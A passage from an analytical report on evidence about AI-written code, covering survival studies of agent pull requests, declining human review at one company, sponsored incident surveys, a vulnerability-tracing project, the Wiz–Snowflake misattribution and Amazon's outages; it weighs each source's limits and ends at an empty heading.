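Another choice was whether to include files that developers did not write by hand, such as copies of other people's libraries and the output of build tools. Projects often replace these files completely, which looks like a change to every line. Almost all of these lines were in human pull requests, and most of the lines were in a single file. Including them makes agent code look very durable, with a hazard ratio of 0.38 for human-supervised agents across all repositories, but the ratio rises to 0.89 when they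 are excluded.

How Rahman and colleagues calculated uncertainty mattered most for Devin. A developer who reformats a 1,000-line file makes one decision, so the changes to those lines are not independent evidence. Treating lines as independent made the confidence intervals for Devin about 50 times too narrow. Under that assumption, 15 of the 22 models that compared Devin's code with human code from all repositories showed that people changed Devin's code sooner. Only three did when Rahman and colleagues allowed for similarities among lines from the same repository.

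The table shows the results with this correction. "Longer" means agent code lasted significantly longer than human code, and "sooner" means people changed it significantly sooner.

| Agents and comparison | Longer | No clear difference | Sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised, all repositories together | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Human-supervised, within the same repository | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, all repositories together | 1 | 18 | 3 |
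| Devin, within the same repository | 0 | 22 | 0 |

With 88 models, some will show a difference by chance. To estimate how many, Rahman and colleagues randomly shuffled the pull requests' authorship labels 500 times and reran all the analyses each time. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many "longer" results for human-supervised agents as the real data did. About 35% produced at least as many "sooner" results for Devin, so its three "sooner" results are not evidence of a real difference.

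The result for human-supervised agents is the best-supported finding in this dispute, but it depends heavily on Copilot. Within the same repositories, Copilot's lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.95), while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. The pull requests date from before August 2025, so they provide little evidence about newer agents.

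The finding of no difference for Devin is much weaker. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more in either direction. Even if people changed Devin's code twice as fast as human code, the comparison would probably not have detected it.

The human group probably included some AI-written code, too. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of supposedly human pull requests, and an estimated 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Developers who used AI without mentioning it would add to that share, so, as in the Cursor study, any real difference may be larger than it looks.

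### Whether more changes are repairs

Researchers often look for words such as "fix" in a commit's description to decide whether it repaired a defect. But one commit whose title began with "fix:" only reformatted 128 lines that Devin had written, so that the project's automated checks would pass. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword matching with three AI models on 618 commits that a person had classified. The AI models agreed with that person about as well as a second person did, while keyword matching did much worse.

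After correction for the AI models' classification mistakes, repairs made up about 24% of the commits that changed code, whether the code came from human-supervised agents, Devin or people. This is some evidence that agent code does not contain many more defects that developers later discover. In the hand-classified commits, however, repairs made up 28.1% of the changes to code from human-supervised agents and 21.1% of the changes to human code. This gap may be a peculiarity of the sample, because it did not appear in the remaining commits, which the AI models classified.

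Rahman and colleagues also approximated Xia and Miller's method with their own data and, like them, found no significant overall difference. For repairs alone, the hazard ratio was 0.68 when keywords identified the repairs and 1.37 when AI models did, and neither was significant. The 1.37, which comes from the more reliable classification, is compatible with Xia and Miller's 1.49 but doesn't confirm it. Xia and Miller checked their classifier against 100 commits and found very good agreement, so its errors may not explain their result.

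The reanalysis could not test the higher rate of follow-up fixes in the same way, because it counted every kind of change, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only confirmed repairs. Their result still suggests that agent code received more early repairs, though the reservation about missing human pull requests applies.

### Why long survival is ambiguous

Code may last because it works well and nobody needs to change it, or because nobody uses it. An agent might add an export function that no customer ever opens. Programmers may also be afraid to change code they don't understand and add a workaround beside it each time they need something new, so the old lines survive while the program becomes harder to maintain. In a survival curve, all of these lines look equally successful, as does the line without a timeout in the CrewAI file.

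A line that is soon changed is just as hard to interpret as one that lasts. Developers may have replaced it because it was wrong or because customers liked the feature and wanted more of it, or a formatting tool may have added a space.

*Will It Survive?* provides some evidence that survival depends on which file the code is in. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files with agent-written code people would later change. Given one file that people later changed and one that they didn't, a simple model that used only the file's size and number of recent changes ranked them correctly 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the best model that used the words in the code. People also tend to leave test files alone for longer, and these contained 35.6% of the lines from human-supervised agents, compared with 24.1% of the human lines. Adjusting for test files and the file's history reduced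 the difference in survival but did not remove it.

Rahman and colleagues reasoned that if agent code lasted only because its defects took longer to appear, repairs should make up a larger share of the changes to it. They found no clear sign of this. But some of the lines had been in use for only five months, and undiscovered defects would not show up among the repairs.

To tell good code from code that is unused or that developers are afraid to change, researchers would need to know how often each part of a program runs, which the companies using it could record. Researchers could also time developers as they change old AI-written code, as Borg and colleagues did with new code. If the developers finish quickly, the code probably lasted because nobody needed to change it, but if they struggle or refuse, the fact that it lasted is a sign of technical debt.

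## Company records and surveys on unchecked AI code and advice

Studies of AI-written code show how long it lasts, but seldom whether anyone read it before merging it. Companies can learn more by matching their logs of AI use with the approvals on each pull request. Surveys cover many more companies, and also people who follow a chatbot's advice, but respondents can report only the problems they noticed and what they believe caused them.

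### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using the company's logs of AI use and 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Hao He also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor.

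Active developers at the company opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably explains only part of the increase. After adjusting for changes that affected all developers in the same month, He et al. estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates. By the end of this period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

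The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up much of the difference with AI review tools.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

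A pull request that only an AI tool has examined still counts as unreviewed. Approvals without a comment are harder to classify, because the reviewer may or may not have read the code. If all of these reviewers read it, about 32% of pull requests were unreviewed by April 2026, up from 11%. If none did, the share was about 79%, up from 61%.

For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it now handled about 310. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. This is close to the case in the stock model where reviewers cannot keep up with new code, although these reviewers did somewhat more work than before.

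### Whether more trouble followed

The researchers looked for signs that thinner review was letting more errors through. The share of pull requests that developers merged declined gradually from 91% to 85%, which they consider essentially flat. They point out that the merge rate is weak evidence about quality because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, but a lower share can still mean more reverts when output grows. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts.

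Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6 and new features by a factor of 2.1, raising the number of fixes per 100 features from about 50 to about 62. The extra fixes may have repaired new AI-written errors, or developers may have used AI to work through old bugs they had never had time for. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also sorted pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which makes their fixes easier to recognise.

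To test for new errors more directly, the researchers checked whether each pull request merged after June 2025 had a bug fix opened by the same author in the same repository within 7 days. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-labelled pull request.

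However, developers who use AI heavily may be busier and open more pull requests of every kind. The researchers therefore ran the same test on new features, which don't repair defects. A feature followed the AI-labelled pull requests 4.8 points more often. They report that the increase in fixes exceeded the increase in features by 0.3 points at 7 days (p = 0.78) and 0.6 points at 14 days (p = 0.63), neither statistically significant. The printed increases for 7 days differ by 0.5 points, not 0.3, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

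The test is also too imprecise to rule out a modest problem. A p-value of 0.78 for a difference of 0.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to +2.4 points. In open-source projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found an excess of about 1.3 points in repairs over 30 days, which would fit within that interval. Their method had much less noise because it counted only confirmed repairs. At the company, the same author made a fix within a week of about 45% of pull requests, and most of these fixes were probably unrelated to the earlier change. The test also misses repairs by colleagues.

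These results also do not show what happens when people stop reviewing, because AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human comment. Comparing pull requests with and without human review would not isolate the effect of skipping it either, since a sensible company lets the safest changes skip review. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have found. If so, flat revert rates would be a sign that automated review was working as a replacement for human review.

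### Why two weeks is too short

A follow-up of 7 or 14 days can detect only errors that appear almost immediately. Of defects with a random trigger that occurs once a year on average, only about 4% would cause a failure within 14 days, and the rest would count as successes. Such a follow-up would also have missed Devin's undefined variable in Firecrawl, which the maintainer removed after 42 days, and the missing timeout in CrewAI.

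Harm that accumulates is even harder to detect this way. If each change makes the program slightly harder to understand, no single pull request needs a repair, but all later work takes longer. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, maintainability and undiscovered defects. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say they cannot rule out other harms.

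A longer follow-up would help, but much of the company's AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended. The company labelled few pull requests as AI-authored before the mandate, and the share rose most steeply after November 2025. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for using AI, because it did not limit spending on the tools and had many new repositories. AI increased output much less in its older repositories, which might contain more undocumented assumptions for an AI to break.

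To measure the effect of human review, a company could send a random half of its low-risk pull requests to a human reviewer and the other half only to automated review. It could then trace incidents back to both groups for a year or more.

### Agent pull requests with no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews on 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in open-source GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review, by a person or an AI, on 61.4% of them. AI agents alone reviewed another 22.7%, so 84% had no visible human participation. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mistakenly cite the 61.4% as the share without a recorded human review, which makes human review look more common than it was.

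Duma and colleagues then compared agent and human pull requests within the repositories that had both.

| Recorded review | All agent pull requests | Agent pull requests in shared repositories | Human pull requests in shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| With some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the same projects, people visibly took part in reviewing about three in ten pull requests, whether a person or an agent wrote them. The 84% figure therefore shows that agent code gets little visible review, but it isn't evidence that projects hold agents to a lower standard than people. AI may still have changed how these projects review all pull requests, but only data from before they used it could show that.

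Code may have been reviewed even if no review was recorded. Duma and colleagues treated every pull request without review comments as unreviewed, because they could not distinguish a silent approval from no review. At the company that doubled its output, people approved or commented on 68% of pull requests but wrote a comment on only 21%, so counting comments alone would have classified 79% as unreviewed. A developer may also read an agent's code closely before opening the pull request, which leaves no record. The filters Duma and colleagues describe do not exclude unmerged pull requests, so some of the code in their study may never have been used.

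Human comments and approvals can also make code look more carefully reviewed than it was. The category for direct human review includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Someone can give such an instruction after reading only the error message. Sign-off rules such as Amazon's have the same limitation, because a person can approve code without reading it closely.

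When people do review AI code, they may put more work into it than into human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human code. At the company, however, the number of rounds was about the same for both.

### What engineering managers report

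Surveys suggest that a lot of code goes into use without close reading. For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 managers and executives in the United States whose organisations use generative AI for software development. Of these, 62% said their teams are often confident enough in AI-generated code to release it "without line-by-line manual verification".

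The 62% figure is the share of managers, not the share of code that goes unreviewed, and "often" could refer to a tenth of the code or nearly all of it. A team that tests a change and reads only its most important parts has also skipped line-by-line verification. This may explain the apparent conflict with the survey of technical debt, in which about 90% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code. Managers may also know less than developers about what happens during a review.

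In the same survey, 78% of managers said that production incidents had increased over the past year. New Relic's website reports this under the heading "78% more incidents", which is a different claim. If 78 of 100 companies went from 10 incidents a year to 11 and the other 22 stayed at 10, the total number of incidents would rise by only 7.8%. The companies were also releasing software more often, so incidents could increase even if each release was as safe as before.

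New Relic also reports that 82% of organisations had at least one "production failure" linked to AI-generated code in six months. It counts compliance and governance issues as failures, though these can occur without a program stopping. New Relic adds that AI-generated code introduces about 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues, but the link for this figure leads to a report by another company, CodeRabbit. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* attributes a similar figure to the New Relic study.

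New Relic argues that misplaced trust may explain the incidents, but the two percentages do not show that teams which check less have more trouble. Of the 200 managers, about 124 said their teams often skip line-by-line checks, and about 156 reported more incidents. Those 156 could include all 124 managers whose teams often skip checks and only 32 of the other 76. They could also include 80 of the 124 and all of the other 76, in which case the teams that checked more had more trouble. New Relic could compare the two groups' answers to find out which is closer to the truth.

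A second survey, of 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, asked more directly about outages. The leaders worked at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the trade publication LeadDev, reports that 81% said their organisation had suffered an outage or other incident "linked to" AI coding tools in the previous six months. The article paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether respondents had to have traced the incident to AI-written code or only had to suspect a link. "Linked to" is also a weaker claim than the headline's "causes".

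The respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. This resembles what Storey calls "cognitive debt". But few engineers fully understood their large programs before AI either, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison.

The companies that paid for these surveys sell remedies for the problems the surveys describe. New Relic sells observability tools, which monitor software while it runs, and in its report it calls the gap between review and production "the strategic opening for the observability category in 2026". It surveyed only people with a say in buying software. The LeadDev figures come from a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted for Undo. Undo focuses on AI-powered analysis of what caused a failure, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).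 In *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, Undo's co-founder Greg Law uses the results to argue that AI tools need better information about what a program did when it ran. A sponsor chooses the questions, whom to ask and which results to emphasise, though this doesn't make the answers false.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In New Relic's survey, 94% of managers rated AI-generated code as better than human code. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* reports that 30% of developers in its 2025 survey had little or no trust in AI-generated code. The questions differ, so the results are compatible, but either one alone would give a misleading picture. In another survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones but described checking both in much the same ways. *Plausible Is Not Enough*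 (2026) notes that these are reported judgements, which may differ from what the reviewers do.

### Why most companies could report an AI incident even if AI code were no worse

Suppose that AI writes 60% of the code at every company, that this code fails as often as human code, and that each company has two incidents caused by faulty code in six months. The chance that both come from human code is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so 84% of companies would truthfully report at least one incident caused by AI-written code. That is slightly more than the 81% in Undo's survey. These assumptions are invented, but 60% is realistic for the managers New Relic surveyed, two thirds of whom said that AI generates or substantially rewrites 51–75% of their weekly code.

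The two surveys are therefore good evidence that managers at large companies commonly believe AI-written code has caused them trouble. To show that it causes more trouble than human code, researchers would need to know how many incidents were traced to each kind of code and how much of each was in use. To show that missing review was responsible, they would also need to know who checked the faulty changes and how often other changes failed after equally good checks.

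The surveys are even less informative about delay. A respondent who reports an incident in the past six months doesn't say when the faulty code was written, so the error could have been made a week or a year before the incident. Managers also cannot report defects that nobody has triggered yet.

### Acting on advice without a second opinion

Advice has no equivalent of a pull request to count, so even the basic rate of non-review comes from surveys. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes a poll published in August by Uswitch, a British service for comparing and switching household suppliers. It found that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, most often about health, money or careers. It also found that 18% of adults, and 40% of Gen Z, the youngest adults, had acted on such advice without a second opinion. If the 18% all belong to the 43%, about two in five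 of those who asked for advice had at some point followed it unchecked.

Among "AI users", 23% said that incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. According to the article's headline, chatbots have harmed more than five million people in Britain. This fits the percentages only if "AI users" means roughly the 43% of adults who had asked for personal advice, since 23% of 43% is about 10% of adults, or some five and a half million people. The problems included embarrassment (30%), financial losses (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%), so the headline figure includes embarrassment as well as more serious harm.

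Advanced Television gives no sample size, survey dates or exact questions. The closest it comes to the wording is whether incorrect advice had caused "a real problem", which respondents could interpret very differently. Uswitch may also have an interest in the result, because people who ask a chatbot which energy or broadband deal to choose may not visit a comparison site. Its technology expert recommends getting a second opinion from a person on important decisions, which is sensible whatever the true rate of harm.

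As with code, the poll does not connect the lack of checking to the harm. The people who reported a problem may also have asked a friend or a doctor, and most of those who checked nothing may have come to no harm. The poll also does not measure how often human advice causes harm. Friends, relatives and professionals give wrong answers too, and some people would have had no advice without the chatbot. People said they preferred a chatbot to a qualified professional because it was faster than waiting for an appointment (43%) or cheaper (41%), among other reasons.

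Self-reports could make the harm look larger or smaller than it is. Someone who loses money may blame the chatbot for a risk that any adviser would have recommended. But a person whose will lacks a required witness because of a chatbot's advice would honestly tell a pollster that the advice had caused no problem, and someone whose medicine is slowly building up in the blood might say the advice had helped. Pollsters could learn more about such cases by recording the advice when people receive it, having an expert check it, and contacting the same people again months or years later.

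## Vulnerability records and outage reports

Public vulnerability records and outage reports describe particular events, so a reader can sometimes trace a fault to one line of code and the day somebody added it. A manager answering a survey, by contrast, can report an outage without knowing which change caused it. Most vulnerability records concern flaws found before any known harm. Companies write the reports on their own outages and decide how much to reveal.

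### From a published vulnerability to an AI tool

*Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced into real software. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) began the project in May 2025. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI tool in ordinary language and using the result, often without reading the code.

The researchers work backwards from advisories, the public notices that warn users about a vulnerability. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the method, which comes down to four steps:

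1. A program collects advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that repaired each vulnerability.
2. It takes the lines that the repair changed and uses a command called "git blame" to find the commits that last wrote them.
3. It searches those commits for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's e-mail address.
4. An AI model analyses the repair to establish what the vulnerability was, then assesses whether each AI-labelled commit introduced it. If the answer is no for all of them, the Radar drops the case.

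In June 2025, a commit with Claude as co-author created a small web server for n8n-workflows, a collection of automation templates. The server's download function joined an unchecked file name from the visitor to a folder name, so a visitor could request files outside that folder. A person later reorganised the code and kept the unsafe line, but the Radar still traced it to the original commit. Georgia Tech SSLab's *CVE-2025-55526* rates the flaw as critical, at 9.1 out of 10.

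The same entry shows that "confirmed" can mean different things on the Radar. It lists the verdict as confirmed with 80% confidence, but also marks the case "unverified" and attributes the decision to an "investigator-override", with no automated checks. A researcher's judgement may be better than an AI model's, but outsiders cannot tell how the investigator reached this verdict.

### What the counts show

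The Radar found about 18 cases over seven months of 2025, then 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. That made 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by 20 March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* classifies 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high risk. Four days later the dashboard showed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, the latest total. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* (2026), an Italian magazine article written after mid-July, still found 78 cases on the dashboard, with coverage up to 24 March. The Radar therefore doesn't show whether the rise continued in the spring.

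The 74 cases are only 0.17% of the advisories. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026), Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, attributes this low share to cases the Radar cannot detect. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, he argues, so a true share this low would make AI-written code "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he does not find credible.

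Zhao is right that we can infer little about safety from the percentage, but undetected cases are only one explanation for why it is so low. The Radar could find a repair for only 24% of the advisories, and it cannot trace the rest to anyone. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories with a repair. Most software in use is also older than today's coding agents. Suppose that the vulnerabilities disclosed this year entered the code evenly over the past five years, and that AI tools wrote 4% of new code in the last six months and none before. If their code was exactly as safe as human code, the Radar would trace only 0.4% of these vulnerabilities to AI tools, even if it missed nothing. The timing and the 4% are rough assumptions, but they show that AI-written code could be safer than human code, equally safe or more dangerous and still produce such a low count.

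### The estimate of five to ten times more

The team believes the true number of cases is five to ten times what it detects, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories, and its developers appear to have relied heavily on vibe coding. But they removed most traces of the AI tools, so the team can confirm only about 20 cases.

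If AI tools wrote the faulty code in all 300, the missing 280 would raise the Radar's total from 74 to 354, a nearly fivefold increase from one project alone. The lower end of the estimate is therefore plausible if AI wrote almost all of OpenClaw's faulty code, which nobody has established. OpenClaw is also a poor basis for a general multiplier, because maintainers of other projects may leave the labels in place. But Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace in any project, so the true number is almost certainly higher than 78.

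SSLab is now building models that recognise AI-written code by its style, such as its variable names and error handling. If such a model mislabelled as AI-written just 2% of the human-written flaws among the 11,200 traceable advisories, it would add more than 200 false cases, nearly three times the present total.

### Why the monthly count rose

Zhao attributes the rise from 6 cases in January to 35 in March partly to greater use of coding agents, since more AI-written code means more AI-written flaws even if its quality stays the same. He also thinks developers now use the tools in riskier ways, because those who used to accept short suggestions now release whole projects they have barely read. The Radar has no data on review, so it cannot be used to test this second explanation.

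A change of tools can also raise the count. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March and Copilot for 4. According to Zhao, Claude Code came first mostly because it "always leaves a signature". When a developer switches from Copilot's inline suggestions to Claude Code, the Radar can start counting the same kinds of mistakes it missed before.

Some of the March rise may also come from scrutiny of one program, OpenClaw, because a popular new program attracts people who look for bugs. OpenClaw accounted for about 20 of the 74 cases and for five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard of 24 March.

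Finally, the count rises partly because people need time to find a flaw and publish an advisory. Many of the flaws that entered programs in late 2025 would have become public only in 2026, so the monthly count would have kept rising for a while even if developers had stopped using AI tools in December.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing vulnerabilities per million AI-written lines of the same age. They would also need to know how much of that code is in use, because few people search unused programs for vulnerabilities. Claude's Code, an analytics website, counted more than 30.7 billion lines that Claude Code added to public repositories in 90 days, but many of those repositories may have no users.

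### A co-author line that pointed to the wrong author

In August 2026 the security company Wiz claimed that GitHub Copilot had written a critical flaw into a public repository belonging to Snowflake, a cloud data company. Wiz's AI agent had found and exploited the flaw. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) reports that the claim about Copilot was discredited within about eight hours.

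The flaw was in a workflow that ran whenever anyone opened an issue (a public report of a problem). The workflow put the issue's title into a shell script, so an attacker could write a title that ended the intended text and added commands. One line checked a property that issues do not have, and its condition was always true. The line therefore let strangers use the workflow, though a quick reader could easily have thought it kept them out.

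The Hacker News, a security news site, read the original commits and found the unsafe change in one by a Snowflake engineer. Copilot's commit had changed a different file. Wiz blamed Copilot because the commit on the main branch listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" among its co-authors. That commit was a squash, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and carries over the names of their co-authors.

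Wiz (2026) corrected its post the same day and now says it is unclear whether the change was AI-assisted. The engineer could have used an AI tool that leaves no label. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, concedes in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that looking at the co-authors "is not enough".

Wiz and GitHub still disagree about the review. Luttwak says GitHub's AI code scanner examined the faulty lines and missed the problem. GitHub says Copilot Autofix neither wrote nor reviewed them. They may partly be talking about different tools, and only GitHub has the logs. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, because Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub.

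The Radar could make the same mistake as Wiz. If "git blame" leads to a squashed commit, the AI model checks whether that commit introduced the vulnerability, but that doesn't establish which contributor wrote the faulty lines. Some labels are stronger evidence than others. When a repository names Devin as the author of a commit, as in one Radar entry on the encryption library wolfSSL, Devin probably wrote it, but a co-author line may mean only that an AI tool took part.

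### From introduction to disclosure

The Radar's entries give the dates of both the faulty commit and the disclosure, so anyone can calculate the time between them.

| Flaw | Written | Public disclosure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n-workflows (Claude Code) | 20 June 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 67 days |
| wolfSSL (Devin) | 5 March 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 379 days |
| Snowflake workflow (probably a person) | 25 August 2025 | 17 August 2026 | 357 days |

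The difference between 67 and 379 days is consistent with how the two flaws are triggered. Anyone who could reach the n8n-workflows server could try a suspicious file name. The wolfSSL flaw affects code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, on certain small ARM chips. An attacker needs physical access to the chip and must disturb it at the right moment so that it uses a corrupted secret value. Tests on an undisturbed chip would not reveal the problem. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3503* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, gives the same disclosure date.

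The start date for the wolfSSL vulnerability is debatable. Georgia Tech SSLab's *CVE-2026-3503* (2026) acknowledges that people had already written code with the same weakness for Kyber, the method on which ML-KEM is based. Devin repeated the design in a new file, and the lab counts this as introducing the vulnerability. If the latency were measured from the human-written code, it would be longer, and AI would not be the original source.

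*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that if agents imitate vulnerable code already in a project, each flaw can lead to more. A reviewer who reads only the new file might accept it because it matches the rest of the program.

The Snowflake case shows how much the measured latency depends on the dates chosen. The faulty lines were 302 days old when Wiz reported them to Snowflake on 23 June 2026, but they had been live for only five days, since Snowflake merged them into the main branch on 18 June. Snowflake repaired the workflow on the day of the report, and Wiz published its account 55 days later. A study could record the flaw's latency as 5, 60, 302 or 357 days. The five-day figure is the relevant one for the risk to Snowflake, because nobody outside could exploit the workflow before it went live.

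Two AI-labelled entries are too few to establish a typical latency. Neither describes an attack, so they measure only the time to disclosure. Claude Code has existed only since February 2025, so none of its flaws could have been much more than a year old in March 2026. Flaws in human-written code can go unnoticed for far longer. Pixee (2026), a security company's newsletter, describes a missing permission check in the database program PostgreSQL that nobody noticed for twelve years.

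### Whether AI now finds flaws sooner

AI tools can also search programs for vulnerabilities, so a flaw that enters a program today may not stay hidden as long as one from 2014. Wiz's agent found the Snowflake flaw on the fifth day, and when its first exploit failed, the agent corrected it without human help. This is impressive, but it is a single success that a security company chose to publicise, and we can't tell from it how many flaws the agent missed.

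Software Mansion's *Vulnerability Research* lists three old flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found: a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The FFmpeg flaw had gone undetected despite extensive fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

Such discoveries can make latency seem longer. If an AI tool finds a 20-year-old flaw and a one-year-old flaw on the same day, the average recorded latency is 10.5 years, even though the tool has just ended both delays. To find out whether flaws now stay hidden for less time, researchers would have to compare flaws by the year they were introduced and allow for those that nobody has found yet.

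Flaws can also remain in programs after they are found. Pixee cites a search of 281 open-source projects in which Claude Mythos found 23,019 candidate bugs, of which people had checked roughly 8%. Anthropic's public dashboard of vulnerabilities found with AI had 7,349 entries by the start of November 2026, some of them still awaiting disclosure. The shortage of competent reviewers that lets flaws into programs also delays their removal. In TechRadar's *Nearly all firms admit they have shipped code they know is vulnerable*, the security company Checkmarx reports that 75% of organisations often or sometimes release code with known flaws.

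The clearest evidence about attackers concerns flaws that have just become public. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy opened a pull request to fix a flaw in the web library cohttp, and within ten minutes his server received requests designed to exploit that exact flaw. The AI model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote him a working attack in under a minute from a vague description. It is unknown whether an AI tool sent the requests, but his experiment shows that one could have written them in time.

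Checkmarx claims that the average time needed to exploit a vulnerability fell from 840 days in 2018 to less than two days now, and predicts that it will fall to one minute within two years. Checkmarx sells security tools, so these figures deserve some caution. They also don't measure how long a flaw was in a program before anyone found it, so a flaw exploited two days after an advisory may be ten years old.

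Faster searching may help attackers most where many projects contain the same flaw. Zhao points out that anyone who finds a faulty pattern in one AI-written program can scan thousands of repositories for it. Defenders can run the same scan, but they must then persuade thousands of owners to make repairs, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired project. In the stock-and-trigger model, AI-aided attackers raise the weekly chance that each remaining defect will be triggered. Well-maintained projects may benefit overall from faster searching, while neglected ones are harmed sooner.

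### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

Amazon held an internal meeting in March 2026 about a series of outages. The Financial Times obtained a related e-mail and briefing note, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises the newspaper's report. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in the e-mail that the site's availability had "not been good recently". The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the system, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The causes it listed included new uses of generative AI for which good practices and safeguards did not yet fully exist.

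Amazon disputed the impression this gave. Its spokesperson, Maxine Tagay, told IT Brew (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*) that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code. She added that the incidents did not involve Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder mentions separate reports that Amazon's AI coding tools may have contributed to two AWS outages.

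Parts of these accounts are compatible. An outage can be related to AI without involving AI-written code, for instance if an engineer follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a setting or lets an agent restart the wrong server. The briefing could also have listed generative AI as one of several contributing factors. But a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes is hard to reconcile with a single AI-related outage, unless the briefing's definition was much looser than the spokesperson's or later investigation changed the count.

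Neither account establishes that unreviewed code caused an outage. Amazon had standard code reviews, so other engineers had presumably approved at least some of the changes. The accounts also omit when engineers made the changes and how long afterwards the outages began, so they provide no evidence about delay. Amazon builds AI coding tools, so it has an interest in defining "AI-related" narrowly. The briefing was written for Amazon's own engineers, but a document meant to prompt action may list unconfirmed causes.

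After the outages, Amazon required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. The rule shows that managers considered the existing review of such changes inadequate, but they could reasonably have tightened it on suspicion alone, without having traced the outages to missing review.

The rule also takes up senior engineers' limited time. Amazon could check whether they read what they approve by occasionally planting a harmless error and recording how often they find it. Unless Amazon can detect AI use otherwise, the rule also depends on engineers admitting to using AI, and slow approvals give them a reason not to.

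### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

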